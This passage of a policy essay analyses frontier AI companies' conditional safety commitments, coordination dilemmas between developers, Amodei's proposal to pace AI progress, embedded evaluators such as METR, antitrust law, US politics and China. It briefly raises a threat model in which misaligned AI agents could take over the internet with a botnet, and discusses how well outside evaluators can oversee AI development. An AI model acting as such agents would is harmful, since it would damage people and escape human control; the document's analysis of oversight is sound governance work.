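It is unclear whether Anthropic now has to delay anything. Its promise for when it is in the lead applies if a highly capable model exists or is imminent, but Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or when it expects them. The promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic probably lacks that evidence, because OpenAI's models are about as strong as its own.

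Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's risk report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

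METR had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible reason, but it exposes a difficulty with any promise that depends on who is ahead, because the evidence that would show rivals whether Anthropic was keeping its promise could also help them catch up.

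Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. This shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without waiting for competitors. But a pause in general release doesn't have to slow training or research inside the company, so it puts Anthropic's sales at risk more than its lead over competitors.

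### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

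Google DeepMind was vaguer in the 2025 revisions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. It didn't say how it would judge whether they had.

OpenAI made a much more demanding promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

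| Promise | What triggers it | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A clear lead, or strong safeguards at every relevant rival | Must delay if its own safeguards fall short |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
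| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others don't adopt similar measures | May not adopt its own |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Must stop competing and help |

In every case the company decides whether the condition holds. That matters most for OpenAI's Charter, because OpenAI would have to declare a competitor both careful and ahead, and then give up its chance of winning. A company in that position could easily avoid conceding by finding fault with the competitor's values.

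The clauses also differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's 2025 clause requires rigorous confirmation before the company lowers its safeguards, so they stay in place if there is doubt. Anthropic has to delay only if the evidence is clear or strong, so it can continue when the evidence is uncertain, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition holds. OpenAI's clause is therefore better designed in this respect, although it gives less information about when the company would stop development.

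### Two companies that wait for each other

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a new model almost ready. Each promises to spend three months on extra tests once it has strong evidence that the other is doing so. Alder sees that Birch isn't running the tests, so it goes ahead without them, and Birch does the same. Both have kept their promises, but neither has run the extra tests. If both had already been running them, the same promises would have required them to continue.

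Now suppose both companies start out testing, and each stops only if it believes the other has stopped. This resembles Anthropic's old policy. If one company wrongly concludes that the other has stopped, it stops too, and the other then has a real reason to stop. If each has a 5% chance of making this mistake every month, the probability that both are still testing after a year is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. With a 1% chance, it is 79%. So a promise that starts from restraint can last, but only if each company can see fairly well what the other is doing.

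Alder could break the deadlock by going first for a short time. If it has a month's lead, it could test for two weeks and stop if Birch doesn't follow, in which case it would lose half its lead. Or each company could promise to test as soon as the other makes the same promise. Once both had promised, both conditions would be met and both companies would have to start. Anthropic's condition depends on the safeguards competitors can already demonstrate, not on what they have promised, so it doesn't work this way.

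### Whether standards can fall step by step

OpenAI's clause limits how far one careless company can lead others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped just over 60%, provided that this added little to the overall risk. The decline would end there unless the rival weakened its own safeguards further to regain its advantage.

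Mistakes about rivals can make the decline go further. Suppose Alder's and Birch's safeguards each stop 90% of attempts, but each company underestimates the other's figure by 10 points. Alder thinks Birch is at 80% and lowers its own figure to 81% to stay just ahead. Birch then thinks Alder is at 71% and drops to 72%, so Alder drops to 63%. Each company believes throughout that it is more careful than the other. OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts and announce any change would probably interrupt this, because Birch could answer with evidence.

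Small increases in risk can also add up. If a company treats each 5% increase as too small to be meaningful, 15 such increases in a row would more than double the risk.

Standards can rise in the same way, as Anthropic's executives emphasize. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic adopted its first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the process a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not neutral, but the mechanism is believable for precautions that put little burden on a company. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because a company that copied the delay could lose more to its competitors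 than it gained in recruits.

### Arguments for and against the new promises

The best argument for a conditional promise is that it can encourage rivals to be careful. A rival could overtake Anthropic during an unconditional pause, but it has less to fear from being careful itself if Anthropic promises to match its precautions. This works only if the rival believes the promise and no third company is ready to overtake them both.

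Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exception, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the last. A promise that becomes very burdensome once a model crosses a threshold also gives the company a reason to deny that the model has crossed it. The new risk reports at least let Anthropic admit that a danger is high without having to stop.

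They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing sign that the company took the danger seriously, while a report in which it admits the danger and justifies the release will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a promise to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals.

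In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Anthropic could rewrite its new promises too, with its board's approval but without anyone else's. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not necessarily break the law.

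Critics can also say that a promise that lapses under competition fails when people need it most. A company with no close rivals has time to test for months and might do so even without a promise. Once rivals are close, it has a strong reason to skip the tests, so a promise could make a difference then. Anthropic's defenders can reply that an unconditional promise would not have survived either, and the events of February support them. But that is as much a reason for promises that somebody else can enforce as it is for weaker ones.

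Anthropic does seem to keep promises that don't slow it down much. In February it set a goal of finding jailbreaks better than all the participants in its *bug bounty*, a program that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, by January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6 with an automated system that it compared with several months of bounties. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it did the work without making it conditional on what competitors did.

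The remaining disagreement is about how much a developer loses when it stops leading. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that its idea of good safety is still far from adequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic would keep some of its influence after losing the lead, which weakens its reason for ending a delay as soon as its lead is no longer significant.

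## Attempts to bind all developers to the same precautions

Alder and Birch could escape their deadlock if a law made both run the three months of tests. If Alder was two months ahead before the tests, it would still be two months ahead afterwards. Neither company would have to judge how careful the other was.

This works only for the developers the law covers. Suppose a third company, Cedar, works abroad and is five months behind Alder. A three-month delay at home would leave Cedar two months behind, but a six-month delay would put it a month ahead. So a common rule can't require a delay longer than the leader's head start over the nearest developer outside the rule without giving up the lead.

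A rule also needs inspectors who can detect cheating and penalties that make it unprofitable. If skipping the tests would earn Birch $3 billion and inspectors would catch it one time in four, the fine has to be more than $12 billion. California's largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 1/12,000 of that amount. Barring Birch from selling the untested model would probably work better, because it would take away the expected profit.

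Work inside a company's laboratory is hard to inspect, as the Soviet weapons program was, and a rule about releases doesn't cover it. Once a developer publishes a downloadable model, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, so a new rule can only stop future releases.

### Amodei's plan

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

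Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He wanted every frontier company to behave as if the July attack had happened to it.

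Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. This agrees with the earlier example in which a year's delay produced eight times as much safety research at the fourth level as at the first.

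His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
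3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that Amodei prefers checkpoints for the second step. For example, a model that could break out of the usual sealed test environments would need certified alignment properties before its developer could release it. Amodei thinks companies could get around limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research more easily than checkpoints. However, Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so a strict checkpoint might become an indefinite halt, and a lenient one might certify very little.

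Amodei's third step includes four possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest to reach. He considers a ban on using AI to make biological weapons feasible. Testing under a global standards body would be hard to enforce. A limit on how fast AI improves itself, modeled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles, is barely possible, and he doesn't expect a full pause any time soon. The missile comparison is optimistic because satellites could count missile silos but can't show how much of a laboratory's research its models do.

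### How the other companies responded

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the three main rivals agreed with Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards the right path but that its details needed work. Altman also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

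None of them committed to anything by agreeing in public. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who opposes a slowdown, isn't a neutral judge, but he proposed a fair test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was a bid for favorable regulation or "an election-season psyop".

Anthropic has done the most to meet it. It let evaluators in, and on November 30 it announced two delays along with its pause in general releases. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike the pause in releases, the second delay slows the company's progress toward a more capable model.

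OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). After the essay, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released a stronger model in November. Altman also put off selling shares to the public, saying OpenAI had too much safety work to do. That removes some pressure from shareholders, though OpenAI was reportedly still trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

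Google, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". Anthropic's Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

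The companies have a financial reason to hesitate. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. But Anthropic's shares, which it had begun to sell by then, rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its delays. One morning's prices prove little, though they suggest that investors don't punish every short delay. If pacing and racing are both stable, as they can be in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company mainly needs good evidence that the others are pacing.

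### Evaluators and bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as the precedent for the first step. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, where they can demand records and question staff throughout the year. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team similar access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that six evaluators had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

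| | Resident bank supervisors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where their access comes from | The law | An invitation from Anthropic |
| What they can do about a problem | Order changes, seek fines, limit the bank's growth | Report it |
| What the public sees | Very little, since most findings are confidential | METR's reports, after Anthropic's redactions |

METR is ahead of the bank supervisors only in that it publishes its findings. It is also allowed to say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. In November, it disclosed the redactions in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

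The larger difference between bank regulators and METR is power. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in 2018 from growing until it had fixed its controls. That limit, which lasted more than seven years, is the closest thing in banking to pacing, and METR can't impose anything like it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

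Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that some of those employees use the same building. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it doesn't mention friendships. The field is small, so a strict rule against social ties might exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

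Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. That much money could solve the staffing problem, but Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reason not to alarm them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund their work. Banks pay for much of their supervision through compulsory fees, so an examiner doesn't need to please the bank to keep the job.

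Supervisors can fail even with legal power and plenty of staff. In 2012 about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the New York Times reported, but none of them was in the office whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. AI evaluators could fail in either way, by watching the wrong team or by finding a fault that nobody has to correct.

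Evaluators also have a harder job than bank supervisors in one respect. A supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum in dollars, but there is no agreed measure of alignment or of how much AI is speeding up research. METR and Anthropic saw much of the same evidence about acceleration in October, and researchers at both were still very unsure how to interpret it. A waiting period is much easier to check, because an evaluator only has to find out when a model was ready and when the company began using it for research. That is a good reason to start with waiting periods, even if a limit on the speed of progress would be closer to what Amodei wants.

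Rivals need less information than the evaluators do. If one trusted body had staff in every company, it could tell Birch that Alder had kept to the waiting period without revealing Alder's methods. This would make Anthropic's conditional promises much easier to check.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint decision to delay model releases looks a lot like such an agreement. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

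Good intentions may not be a defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association said that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down. In 1969 the US government accused the country's largest car makers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, protecting themselves at the public's expense.

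In a footnote to his essay, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, with the government as mediator. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

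The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Three executives endorsed a competitor's essay on the day it appeared, which is suggestive, but none of their posts named a date, a model or an amount by which anyone would slow down. The law also lets competitors say or even do similar things if each decides for itself. Whatever the court decides, the suit could make company lawyers nervous about the next conversation between the companies.

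Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggest ways to organize safety talks until the government takes charge. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). That position seems right for talks about testing methods or incident reports, which don't reduce competition much. Guidance would give weaker protection to a pact to delay products, since private plaintiffs could still sue.

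Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement between companies on pace, but it doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone. It also allows competitors to lobby Congress together for a law that imposes the same delay on everybody. Such a law would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves.

### Washington

The White House has shown that it can stop a model. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks, by Parekh's account, and then restricted OpenAI's. But it has wavered on whether it wants general rules. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The accord followed two weeks later, and in early October Trump set up an AI task force.

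In November President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary, which is roughly what the accord provides.

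Members of Congress had begun to demand action before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. After the elections, Amodei published what he called an early outline of a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside each company. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees with both conditions. Some proposals in Washington would instead stop states from making their own rules.

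Critics say such safety rules protect the companies already at the top. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, published before the September essay, compares them to approval rules that a drug company designs to be so expensive that nobody can sell a cheap generic. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), accepts that a race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. A rule that slowed everyone equally would keep the company in front.

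Amodei defended Anthropic's approach on X in August. What appears to be the same post, preserved in The Code/X Archive, says Anthropic tries to support rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones. It cites SB 53 and SB 1047, which it says completely exempted companies below a certain size. This slightly overstates SB 53's exemption, since the bill puts lighter duties on smaller companies if they train very large models, but the main point is correct. Checkpoints would also tend to shrink Anthropic's lead, because the most capable developer reaches each one first and has to wait while the others catch up.

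The charge is stronger for downloadable models. If developers had to guarantee safeguards that users couldn't remove, Anthropic could keep selling access to Claude, while a company that publishes its models might have to stop publishing them. The hazard could justify such a rule, since nobody can withdraw a published model. But the rule would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, which is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write it.

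Karpf's larger objection is that the industry shouldn't police itself at all. Anthropic's steps are a partial reply, because the company accepted delays and let outsiders in before any law required it to. But it can reverse those steps just as freely, and other developers don't have to follow them. Without a law, the objection about less careful rivals remains almost as strong as before.

### China

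Amodei accepts that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American companies slowed down more than that, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Sacks and others argue that any slowdown would help China catch up.

If American companies moved at half the speed of Chinese ones, the three-month lead that Raschka estimated would last six months and give the American companies three extra months for safety work. A six-month lead would last a year and give them six extra months. Both are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, though unreleased models on either side could make the true lead longer or shorter.

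The plan is also meant to lengthen the American lead over China. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, prevent the theft of models, and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American ones. He supports three bills on chip exports. If the controls work, they make a longer slowdown in the United States safer, but they also make Chinese cooperation less likely. China has described the proposal as a Cold War tactic. That is unfair to the parts about testing and evaluators, but a government would understandably be suspicious of a plan in which it slows down while its rival stays ahead.

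*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Threats might persuade China to negotiate, but they could also confirm its view that the real purpose is to hold it back. There has been some modest cooperation. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though it doesn't require either side to give up anything.

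Other critics think Amodei exaggerates the danger of falling behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". It isn't clear how a few months' advantage in one kind of model would turn into military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If Bauschard is right, democracies could safely slow down more than Amodei thinks, by somewhat more than their lead.

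### Pacing or stopping

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If each model takes four months to help build the next, a 14-day wait makes that cycle about 12% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. The difference would grow if AI sped up research. However fast the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26.

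The shorter wait is therefore a way to show that a rule could work, but it does little to prevent a rapid takeoff. Its effect may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because the company can keep using its previous model for research while it waits. Anthropic would lose more by adopting the longer wait alone, so it wants a law. Mowshowitz argues that even the legal proposal is too weak for a technology this dangerous.

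Some people want development to stop altogether. The four nonprofits suing in California want a court to freeze new models, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that no amount of extra care would make superintelligence safe with present methods. Others want governments to agree on a slowdown before companies go further. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public campaign launched in the autumn to demand an international agreement to slow AI down.

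Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and delay great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Martin attributes a more fatalistic argument to the industry. If someone will eventually invent the technology anyway, an indefinite pause isn't practical, and the most anyone can do is slow it down enough to get the safeguards ready.

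Pacing and a halt would both need inspectors inside the laboratories, control over the supply of chips and some agreement with China. A government that could enforce a 90-day wait could also extend it if the safety work wasn't finished. People who want a halt therefore have a reason to support these measures even if they think pacing is inadequate. Their main worry should be that a regulator under commercial pressure might let a model through because the waiting period had ended, even if nobody had shown that the model was safe.
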